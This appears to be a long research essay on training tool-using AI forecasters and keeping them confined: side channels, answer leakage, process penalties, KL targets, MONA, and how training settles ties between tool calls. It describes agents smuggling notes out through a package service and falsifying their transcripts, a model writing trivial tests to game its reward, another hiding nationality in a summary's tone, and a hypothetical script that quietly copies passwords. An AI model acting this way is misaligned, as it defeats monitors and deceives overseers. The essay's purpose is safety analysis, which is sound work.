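Pure computation also has effects, since it uses electricity and processor time. On a shared machine, a long simulation slows down other programs, which can detect the delay. If the predictor can deliver its answer at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, the timing can convey 10 bits of information. The scaffold can prevent the answer's timing from conveying information by releasing every answer at a fixed time. The electricity use rarely matters, and the approximate version of the condition can allow for it.

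A connection that nobody knows about is harder to allow for. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a physical example. In the experiment, an evolutionary algorithm searched for a design for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, using ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The algorithm built each candidate in real hardware and scored its output against a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Since a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

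Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently become radio receivers and were amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady during the two milliseconds of sampling. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, and others had stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench.

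Information flowed inwards in this experiment, so it does not show a confined system affecting the outside world. It is also a poor model of a language model in a sandbox, because the algorithm could rewire analogue components directly, whereas a program normally works through digital hardware whose designers tried to suppress such effects. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt any argument that a system is sealed because its designers know of no opening. In the OpenAI incident that Lu and Bengio recount, agents found a much more ordinary opening and passed notes through a package-installation service.

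Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to specify in advance every way a circuit can interact with its surroundings. They regard this as a limitation of simulations, but it is an advantage for someone trying to restrict a predictor, because a simulated database can respond only in ways that somebody programmed. The simulation itself still runs on a physical machine, however.

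Cohen and colleagues describe in an appendix how to isolate the system physically. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage to block radio waves, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either gap rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure. They consider every way they know for information to cross space, including neutrinos, though a person's body blocks only about one every few years. Even so, they claim only to keep the leak below a chosen number of bits. They think a large company could afford such a room. It would be absurd for a system that forecasts software releases, but less so for one much more capable than its operators.

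### What restriction costs in accuracy

Restricting the tools is attractive only if the forecasts remain good. Published experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost, though they differ in their questions and methods.

The clearest comparison is between no search and a frozen corpus. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used an archive of about a million news articles from 60 sources. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. For each one, a retrieval program picked the five most relevant passages from articles published at least a month before the question resolved. Adding these passages raised accuracy, meaning how often the model's best guess was right, by 9 to 18% across several models. More than five passages brought little further improvement.

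This predictor makes no tool calls. As in LawZero's scaffold, ordinary code chooses the passages and the model only reads them. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a similar setup in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They collected news headlines for each of 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, added 100,000 synthetic questions, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

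*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that training of this kind leaves the policy for gathering information untrained, and presents this as a shortcoming. It is also a safety benefit, since a model that makes no calls has no tool policy that could go wrong.

The drawback is that training cannot recover evidence the collector missed. Afifi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeen and colleagues (2026) in which training improved a large model's forecasting score by 7 points with the results of earlier research and by 3 points without them. That research was also frozen before training began. Afifi and colleagues wanted to see what happens when the model does its own searching, and compared their trained model with several commercial models that had the same tools.

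| Work | What the forecaster could use | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Headlines collected beforehand | 0.190 for the trained model, 0.151 for the market |
| Afifi and colleagues | Live search with a date filter, market price hidden | 0.254 for the trained model, 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Afifi and colleagues | The same, with the market price visible | 0.186 to 0.215 across models, 0.189 for the market |

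The rows from different works are not comparable, because Afifi and colleagues kept only questions that the market had not effectively settled. But a forecaster that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25 on any set of questions. With the market price hidden, every model they tested scored slightly worse than 0.25, despite having live search. Their trained model beat the commercial ones, but these scores are weak evidence that live search helps much on hard questions.

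The market price helped far more. Hiding it raised the Brier score by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for the small model, with or without training. But a scaffold could save that single number each morning, so the contents of the store may matter more than whether the predictor can browse.

Calibration is even less useful for judging how much restricting the tools harms the forecasts. Afifi and colleagues report that calibration error after training was 0.103 in a run with search turned off, compared with 0.128 with search. The lower error does not mean that search made the forecasts worse, since a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much.

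None of these experiments tests one model on the same questions with no search, with a frozen corpus and with live search. Research tools helped all 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo*, so removing search altogether would probably reduce accuracy. It is still unclear how much of that loss a good frozen corpus would recover.

### Leaked answers

Live search also looks better in tests than it is. Most tests use questions that have already resolved, so the web contains the answers. Date filters are meant to remove them, but Chandak and colleagues cite work by Paleka and colleagues (2025) that found these filters unreliable. A publisher may update an article after the date printed on it. The ranking of search results can also reveal the outcome, because a search engine may promote pages that became important later.

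A few leaks can distort a comparison. If a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.20 and search reveals the answer to 5% of the questions, its measured score falls to 0.19. That improvement is nearly as large as the gap between Turtel and colleagues' model and o1. The gap between Afifi and colleagues' model and Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.002, and a leak on 1% of questions could produce it if only one of the models used the leaked answers.

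Leaks affect training as well as testing. Under a final-answer loss, a page that reports the outcome is the best evidence a predictor can find, so training rewards queries that find such pages. The predictor may then learn to look for reports of the result, which is useless when the event has not happened yet. Chandak and colleagues found a related kind of leak in questions that a language model had written from news articles. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse, but training improved them once the researchers had removed the leaks.

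The choice of questions can leak answers even without search. If a set of resolved questions collected in June includes "Will version 4.0 ship by December?", the answer must be yes, because the question could have resolved early only if the package had shipped. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also had another model flag news that should not have been available yet, and dropped the affected questions.

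Afifi and colleagues filter live results in three stages. They block prediction-market sites, remove material dated after the cutoff, and use another language model to judge each remaining result. This probably stops most leaks, but it can also remove useful evidence. In one transcript, the predictor had to predict on 11 June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages the predictor tried to read, and one of its searches returned only a single article from August 2024. The predictor then reasoned about what Trump might do if elected in 2024. It gave the meeting a probability of 0.20, and the meeting did not take place.

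A frozen archive avoids the problem of later edits, because nobody can update it. It still needs accurate dates, since newspapers sometimes report an event late, which is one reason for Chandak and colleagues' one-month gap. The gap makes their corpus less useful than a frozen corpus could be in practice. A forecaster working on 8 February doesn't need the gap, because the outcome does not exist yet and cannot leak. A snapshot from that morning would also meet the no-outside-effect condition, which requires only that the predictor's calls have no influence on what gets copied.

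Such a snapshot is incomplete. Many news organisations, including Reuters and the Associated Press, now block the service that compiled Chandak and colleagues' archive. A snapshot also can't contain information that is produced only on request, such as a maintainer's answer to an email.

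## The view that the process must be scored

A snapshot of the web may lack the one page that matters, and a predictor limited to saved files can still choose between Test A and Test B. Developers who dislike these drawbacks can change what training measures. They can add a process score, which is any training signal that depends on the transcript and not only on the final answer. Training then minimises the expected value of

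$$L+S,$$

where $L$ is the final-answer loss and $S$ is a penalty computed from the transcript. Two tool policies with the same expected $L$ no longer tie if their expected $S$ differs. This goes straight to the problem, but $S$ can only separate calls that differ in something it measures.

### A price for each call

The simplest process score charges a fixed amount for every call. Here is its effect on the package with no past releases, at a price of 0.01 per call:

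| Calls before answering | Expected Brier loss | With the price added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The database | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| The mirror instead | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| The database, then the mirror | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| The database, then an irrelevant script | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| The database, then the separate source | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| Sends the fix | 0.010 | 0.020 |

With the penalty on tool calls, a predictor at the optimum drops the second lookup and the irrelevant script, because they add to the penalty without improving the final answer. The penalty doesn't affect the choice between the database and the mirror, or a message hidden in the wording of a query. A developer could set a higher penalty for using the mirror, but would first have to decide that the mirror is worse.

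A penalty on each call can also discourage useful calls. Reading the separate source lowers the loss by 0.035, so the predictor would skip it if the penalty were 0.04. A flat penalty also favours powerful calls. Sending the fix beats reading two sources by 0.045 without the penalty, and the penalty widens the gap to 0.055 because sending the fix takes only one call. A predictor could also put ten requests into one script and incur the penalty once.

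Superfluous calls are common enough to make penalizing calls attractive. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 221 runs on GAIA, a set of questions that take many steps and several tools. The model labelled 68% of the calls removable, meaning that skipping them or merging them with a neighbouring call would have preserved the evidence for the answer.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced OTC, an influential way to discourage tool calls, in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* OTC multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of calls. In one version, with a limit of four searches, the factor for $m$ calls is $\cos\frac{m\pi}{2m+4}$, which is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one and 0.50 for four. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues instead added the reward for few calls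 to the reward for correctness, the model raised its total by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

CARE-PO gives each training question its own budget of calls, which a language model estimates beforehand from a successful run. It also lists the facts that a run should find. In the default setting it multiplies the value of the answer by

$$1+0.5\tanh(1-u),\qquad u=\frac{\text{calls made}}{\text{budget}}+\text{share of the listed facts not found},$$

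and counts an exact repeat as two calls. With a budget of four, a run that finds every fact in two calls gets a factor of 1.23, while one that takes eight gets 0.62. A run that makes no calls and guesses correctly gets 1.00, the same as one that finds everything and spends its whole budget.

| Method and model size | Test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC, 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
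| OTC, 3 billion | Natural Questions | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| CARE-PO, 27 billion | GAIA | 10.66 → 5.20 | 51.3% → 57.4% |
| CARE-PO, 9 billion | GAIA | 8.26 → 3.42 | 40.2% → 39.8% |

The CARE-PO rows show its low-effort setting. They start from a model without this training, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra training rather than the penalty on calls. The OTC rows start from a model already trained on correctness alone, so they test the penalty more fairly. In both cases, models made far fewer calls with little or no loss of accuracy, except for the smallest model. *AdaTIR* (2026), however, reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy for OTC on competition mathematics. Its own method, which accounts for question difficulty, made 44.4% fewer calls on one such test and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

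Penalties for tool calls can also backfire. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether. This happened when Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC, which compares each run with the shortest correct run the model has produced. As the runs got shorter, the standard got stricter, and after 300 training steps the model was making 0.01 calls per question. CARE-PO avoids this partly by fixing its budgets in advance. But a language model classified 21% of the calls CARE-PO had removed from the 9-billion-parameter model as necessary. That model also became less accurate on four sets of simpler questions, falling from 75.8% to 63.2% on one of them.

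These results are good for anyone who pays for the calls. They matter less for safety, because CARE-PO checks only whether some reply contains each listed fact. It would give the same credit for using the database, the mirror, or a script that finds the fact and also copies passwords.

### Labels for each step

A person or a model can instead judge each step on its merits. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of supervision to Uesato and colleagues' 2022 work on mathematical word problems, which Lightman and colleagues extended in 2023. More recent work applies it to models that search.

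Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, label two kinds of bad step. An over-search looks up something the model already knew. To detect one, they put the search query to the model on its own, without the search results, and a second model checks whether the answer matches what the search step concluded. An under-search is a step in which the model relies on memory and gets something wrong. A correct answer in the right format then earns

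$$1+0.4\times\frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus had an over-search rate of 2.3%, compared with 5.2% for the same model trained without it. The under-search rate fell from 43.3% to 32.6%, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. So most of the bad steps were missing searches, and these remained common after training. This comparison is fairer than the one in the paper's summary, which compares the 2.3% over-search rate with more than 27% in earlier work.

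Wu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only half of the labels:

| Steps that the bonus covers | Over-search rate | Under-search rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 47.5% | 59.3% |
| Searches only | 4.9% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Steps from memory only | 6.6% | 16.9% | 63.3% |
| Both | 4.9% | 38.1% | 64.1% |

Penalising only unnecessary searches made the model too reluctant to search, much as a price on calls can.

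These labels would not settle the choice between the database and its mirror, or even discourage a predictor from reading both. The test for over-searching checks what the model knows without any search results, so a second lookup of the same fact still counts as a good step. A run can therefore raise its bonus by repeating a good search. A run with one good step and one bad one earns 1.20. If it repeats the good search eight times, nine of its ten steps are good and it earns 1.36. Training apparently didn't lead to this kind of repetition, since searches per question fell from 2.45 to 1.75 in a comparison between 3-billion-parameter models.

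Other labels could distinguish between tool calls that lead to the same final-answer loss. A reviewer could mark as bad every query to the mirror and every script that opens a network connection it doesn't need. Such labels work because they use information that can't be inferred from the final answer.

### Scores that measure progress

Writing labels by hand is slow, and an alternative is to compute them from the answer. Suppose the predictor gives a probability after every call, and the call's reward is any increase in the log probability of what actually happened. If the release turns out to be on time, a database listing of "on schedule" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, for a reward of $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.588$. Agreement from the separate source raises it to 0.988, for a further reward of 0.093.

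The total is $\ln(0.988/0.5)=0.681$, which depends only on the first and last probabilities because the intermediate terms cancel. The first probability is the same for every tool policy, and the logarithm of the last one is the log score with its sign reversed. Training on the total is therefore the same as training on the final answer, although it looks like supervision of the process. Reading the mirror adds 0.588 if the predictor reads it instead of the database, and nothing if it reads it after the database. Running the password script brings no reward or penalty.

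Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each transcript so far, and let each call earn the change in that number:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(h_{i+1})-\Phi(h_i)\big]=\Phi(h_{n+1})-\Phi(h_1).$$

If $\Phi$ has the same value at the end of every run, all runs receive the same total bonus, so the set of optimal policies doesn't change. Rewards of this form are called potential-based shaping. They can make training much faster because the predictor gets feedback before it answers, but they can't rank two calls that the original loss left tied.

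Progress scores usually end at different values in different runs, since some runs end with better forecasts. The bonus then adds a second final-answer score to the first. If the two scores differ, they might separate Test A from Test B, which tie under the Brier score but not under the log score, but they can't separate the database from the mirror, which tie under every proper score.

A progress score would also reward the predictor for sending the fix. The more closely a step score tracks success on the final answer, the less it can correct flaws in the final-answer loss.

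### A target for whole transcripts

Another approach is to specify how often each transcript should occur. Developers often do this unintentionally when they penalise a model for moving away from its starting tool policy, called the reference policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$.

Suppose that the tools are deterministic, so that a given call at a given point always gets the same reply. The predictor's choices then determine the whole transcript, and it can produce any distribution over transcripts. Let $L(T)$ be the expected final-answer loss after transcript $T$. Training minimises

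$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L(T)]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(T)}{\pi_0(T)}\right]
=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(T)}{\pi_0(T)\,e^{-L(T)/\beta}}\right].$$

Dividing $\pi_0(T)e^{-L(T)/\beta}$ by its sum over all transcripts, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(T)=\frac{\pi_0(T)\,e^{-L(T)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The objective is then $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus the constant $\beta\ln Z$. A divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this argument for whole transcripts, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also points out that the optimum is unique.

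So a KL penalty restores the single right answer that the final-answer loss could not provide. In an example with $\beta=0.05$, the predictor may make one lookup, with or without the password script:

| What the predictor does | Expected Brier loss | Reference probability | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.25 | 50.0% | 3.9% |
| Reads the database | 0.09 | 44.1% | 84.7% |
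| Reads the mirror | 0.09 | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| Reads the database with a script that also copies passwords | 0.09 | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The reference policy and the optimal policy both pick the database over the mirror 9 to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it towards reward. But the penalty preserves only the ratio between calls with equal losses. The password script became nearly twice as common because it included a useful lookup, although nothing rewarded the copying.

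When replies are random, the predictor controls its calls but not its whole transcript. The optimum then has the same form for each call, with $L(T)$ replaced by the lowest expected penalised loss achievable after that call. Two calls for which this loss is equal again keep their reference ratio.

The formula also limits how common a harmful transcript can become. Since the loss is never negative, no transcript's probability can grow by a factor of more than $1/Z$, which is at most $e^{\bar L/\beta}$, where $\bar L$ is the average loss of the reference policy. In the example $\bar L$ is 0.17, so the limit is $e^{3.4}$, or about 30. If the reference policy makes a harmful call once in a million runs, the optimal policy makes it at most 30 times in a million. This limit resembles the factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ in LawZero's theorem, except that developers could estimate it by measuring the reference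 policy's loss. But it weakens quickly as $\beta$ shrinks, and at $\beta=0.005$ it is about $6\times10^{14}$, which is too large to guarantee anything. A large $\beta$ gives a useful limit but worse forecasts, since the predictor more often answers without looking anything up.

The penalty has to apply to the whole transcript. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this with a penalty on only the total share of good and bad choices, which does not affect how probability is divided among equally good choices. If the reference policy gives every call a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as an advantage because it stops a model from settling on a few outputs, but it also means that the probability of a harmful call never reaches zero.

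*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, a target that doesn't depend on the reference policy. Applied to transcripts, this target would make the database, the mirror and the password script equally likely, since their losses are equal. The target is also unique, but uniqueness is valuable only if somebody has checked the target, and this one is much worse than the reference policy, which ran the script only 1% of the time.

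Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, show how to train a model on an explicit target. They treat everything the model writes between a question $X$ and an answer $Y$ as an unobserved variable $Z$, which can include tool calls. The target is its posterior,

$$p(Z\mid X,Y)\;\propto\;p(Z\mid X)\,p(Y\mid X,Z).$$

Here $p(Z\mid X)$ is the probability that the original language model writes $Z$, and $p(Y\mid X,Z)$ is the probability it then assigns to the right answer. This distribution is the KL optimum above with the log score and $\beta=1$, so if two sequences of calls make the right answer equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as under the original model.

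Hu and colleagues reach the target with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. In one experiment, they asked a model for random integers from 0 to 100 and rewarded all valid integers equally, which creates the kind of tie at issue here. The equal rewards gave an ordinary method no signal to correct the model's bias towards some integers, and the bias remained. With GFlowNet training, the model's divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

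They also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to add and subtract with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so the model had to break each problem into a series of calls. It practised on problems with three or four numbers, using 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
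| Maximising reward (PPO) | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Matching the target (GFlowNet) | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The model trained to maximise reward produced sequences that scored well but weren't valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to a reward that didn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. Training a model to match the whole distribution made it less dependent on any single flaw in the reward.

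Bengio, who worked on this study, later built the idea into Scientist AI. He and his colleagues contrast reward maximisation, which can settle on any one of several good policies, with methods designed to find all the ways of getting a high reward.

The calculator is a very safe tool, so these results show that a model can learn a target over tool calls, but not that the target is good. For a predictor with web access, the natural reference policy is a language model trained on human text. A developer would want to improve this policy first, for example by training it on transcripts that people had checked or by setting the probability of forbidden calls to zero. Most of the safety work would then go into the reference policy.

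### Approval before the result

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it, so a final-answer loss can reward a predictor for fetching a key several calls before it opens the file. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits each action only with the reward for that action. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

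Under MONA, the reward for fetching the key or sending the maintainers a fix depends only on the overseer's judgment of that action, even if the fix makes the forecast almost certain to be right. The final answer can still receive a Brier score, so the predictor still gets the best expected score by reporting its posterior.

Farquhar and colleagues state this in terms of the incentive diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but no later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control all of them. The shaping theorem doesn't apply to MONA, because the cancellation happens only when training adds up the scores from the whole run.

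In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, which the researchers scored with the model's own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

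In another, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

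The researchers then switched to approving each summary according to whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it. The model went back to signalling nationality, even though training still credited each step separately. So the timing of approval matters. If an overseer rates tool calls by how much they improved the forecast, sending the fix gets a high rating.

MONA makes the predictor less accurate, because the predictor learns only strategies that the overseer expects to work. Suppose that late-night activity on a project's chat server is a good sign of a delayed release. Ordinary training could discover this, but an overseer who didn't know it would see no point in querying the server. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to rule out anything like move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to experts until after the game. They don't recommend the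 method for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

MONA also doesn't help with harm from a single step. The password script takes only one call, so the overseer must notice the danger by reading the script. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable harm. A tool that accepts any program doesn't meet this standard, so MONA works best with tools that somebody has already restricted.

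### What the judge has to know

All of these methods depend on someone's judgement, whether in a label, a budget, a reference policy or an approval. One objection is that a judge who knew which calls were right could write them into the scaffold. The judge may also be wrong, or the predictor may learn to fool them.

Part of the answer is that recognising a good plan is usually easier than producing one, as Farquhar and colleagues argue. Their method also worked with quite poor judges. In the programming experiment, the approvals ignored how much the tests covered, which was the weakness that ordinary training exploited. In a small grid world, they added large random errors to the approvals and still found a planning horizon at which the agent did its task without cheating.

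The judge needs even less information to score loss-neutral calls. The final-answer loss already rewards informative calls, so the process score only has to separate calls that are equally informative. If a judge flags the password script 2% of the time and a plain lookup 1% of the time, any penalty for being flagged makes the script score worse than the lookup on average. The predictor also gains nothing by disguising the copying, because leaving it out scores at least as well.

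Calls that lower the loss are much harder to deter. Sending the fix lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.08 compared with reading the database. If the judge catches it 10% of the time, the fine must exceed 0.8 to remove the incentive. If the predictor finds a wording that halves its chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 1.6. Large fines also increase the penalty from false alarms. With a fine of 0.8 and a 5% chance of a false alarm, consulting the separate source incurs an average fine of 0.04 but lowers the loss by only 0.035, so the predictor stops consulting it.

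Gaming is therefore most likely where the final-answer loss and the process score disagree. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because a capable model may learn to hide its reasoning or actions from the monitor instead of changing them. Training on outcomes that are already fixed removes the largest disagreement. The judge also needs an accurate transcript, but some agents in the OpenAI incident had learned to falsify theirs.

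When two calls are both harmless, like Test A and Test B, there may be no right choice for the judge to identify. A developer could let users choose or break ties in the Brier score with the log score, which would select Test B.

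## What training does with tool calls the loss ignores

When two tool calls lead to the same loss and nobody has specified which to prefer, training still settles on one behavior, and the views described so far disagree about which. If the choice is random, a predictor's loss-neutral calls will be arbitrary and mostly harmless. If the predictor keeps its tendencies from before training, the calls will be about as safe as those tendencies. But if a hidden aim can determine these calls, they could be dangerous even when every forecast is good.

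### Two lookups with the same reward

Suppose a predictor must make exactly one lookup, and it picks the database with probability $p$ and the mirror with probability $1-p$. A language model gives each option an adjustable score and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With two options, $p$ depends only on $\theta$, the database's score minus the mirror's, and $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

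Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train a model on rewards, adjust $\theta$ after each run:

$$\Delta\theta=\begin{cases}+\eta A\,(1-p) & \text{if the predictor picked the database}\\ -\eta A\,p & \text{if it picked the mirror.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the run scored than a baseline such as the average run. Both lookups have the same expected advantage $\bar A$, so the expected change is

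$$\eta\bar A\,\big[p(1-p)-(1-p)p\big]=0.$$

Individual runs still change $\theta$. If the predictor happens to reason well after one lookup and badly after the next, training makes the lookup more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. If the advantage is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $\eta=0.2$, the typical change in $\theta$ is $0.2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Chance of picking the database | Typical change in $\theta$ per run | Typical change in the chance |
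|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.54 points |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 points |

So the policy drifts at random. It has no tendency to move toward either extreme, but it changes more slowly near them and takes a long time to leave. Starting from 50%, it needs about 600 runs on average to reach a 90% preference for one lookup or the other, and about 5,900 to reach 99%. It is equally likely to end up preferring either lookup. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) shows the same effect with three options, where the noise in the updates under standard methods vanishes when one option has all the probability.

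An initial preference makes an outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A predictor that starts at 90% for the database reaches 99% for the database first in about 74% of cases, and 99% for the mirror first in the other 26%. A call that starts at 1% will usually be between 0.5% and 1.9% after 1,000 runs, so drift alone is unlikely to turn a rare harmful call into a common one.

The natural policy gradient divides each adjustment by the probability of the chosen option, so its steps grow instead of shrinking as probabilities approach 0 or 1. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this rule on a choice between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with a reward of 0. They set the baseline at −1, below both rewards, so each choice made the chosen option more likely. At three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the option with no reward.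 Since chance can make training settle on the worse of two options, it can also make training settle on one of two equally good options.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures how fast an algorithm commits to an action that it keeps sampling. Under the plain softmax rule, the probability of choosing a different action falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ samples. This is slow enough that the algorithm will eventually try a different action, though perhaps long after a real training run would have ended.

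Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied an extreme case in which a coin toss decides the reward, so every response does equally well on average. For two actions, they calculated that the policy tends to become more lopsided when the more likely action has a probability below 0.824, and less lopsided above that. But most training code also uses clipping, which limits how much one update can raise the probability of a response. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on coin tosses, its outputs became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. Whether a predictor commits to one of two equally good calls may therefore depend on clipping settings that its developers chose for other reasons.

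### Common calls crowd out rare ones

The expected gradient is zero only when the tied calls are the only options. With a worse option present, plain softmax training favours whichever good call was more common at the start. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, $r_i$ its expected reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, the expected adjustment to its score is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

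Two equally good calls have the same $r_i-\bar r$, but the more common one has a larger $p_i$, so its score rises faster. The predictor makes that call more often, so training reinforces it more often.

An exact calculation is possible for the earlier example with the password script, in which all three lookups have the same expected loss.

| What the predictor does | Before training | After training |
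|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 50.0% | 4.0% |
| Reads the database | 44.1% | 93.2% |
| Reads the mirror | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Reads the database with the password script | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Calls to the database were 9 times as common as calls to the mirror at the start of training and 40 times as common at the end. A KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 9. Calls to the password script became rarer, although nothing penalised the copying.

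This is good if the starting model's most common habits are harmless. But suppose most of its useful scripts also sent a usage report to an outside company, because many scripts in its training text did. The same process would then make nearly all of its scripts send one.

The calculation gives every option its own score, but in a real network the options share parameters, so rewarding one lookup also makes similar lookups more likely. That could make the password script more likely, since it looks much like a plain one.

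### Credit for the whole transcript

Many developers train tool-using models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several runs on the same question, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and gives every step in a run the same advantage. A useless call in a good run therefore receives as much credit as the call that found the answer.

In an example from *TRIAGE* (2026), GRPO reinforced all 22 segments of a successful run in a text game about household tasks, including ten that were redundant repeats. Of the other twelve, four completed the task, seven gathered new information and one did nothing in particular.

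These accidents can cancel out within a group of runs, but often they don't. Suppose a predictor makes eight runs on a question, four better than average and four worse, and in each run has an independent 50% chance of querying the mirror after reading the database. The mirror query gains a point for each good run it appears in and loses a point for each bad one. The total is zero on average, but exactly zero in only 27% of groups. In the rest, the query gains or loses credit for results it did not affect. Whole-transcript credit is a major source of the noise behind the drift.

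The errors may not cancel even on average, because common methods weight runs by length and clip large updates. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that the net credit for tool calls can be negative. This happens whenever failed runs contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, even if most runs succeed and the calls work. Models also tend to retry failed calls, which makes failed runs longer and the problem worse. Many methods give longer runs more weight, and in 73.6% of batches this weighting turned the net credit from positive to negative.

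In that experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems first improved and then became less accurate than a comparison model without tools. It kept calling its tools about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. Negative credit probably didn't reduce tool use because it applies to whatever the model did at each point in a run, so it doesn't consistently favour the alternatives to a tool call.

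In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) assign credit more carefully. Their model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. During training they ask it for an answer just before the tool call and again afterwards, and score the call by the difference. If both answers are right, the call gets no credit for the final answer. This would remove the accidental credit for the mirror query. It wouldn't help with the password script, which improves the answer and so would get full credit, including for the copying.

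### Habits from earlier training

A predictor built from a language model starts with that model's habits. If the arguments so far are right, habits that the final-answer loss doesn't penalize will usually persist or grow. The integer experiment by Hu and colleagues is a small confirmation, since ordinary training didn't remove the model's bias towards some integers.

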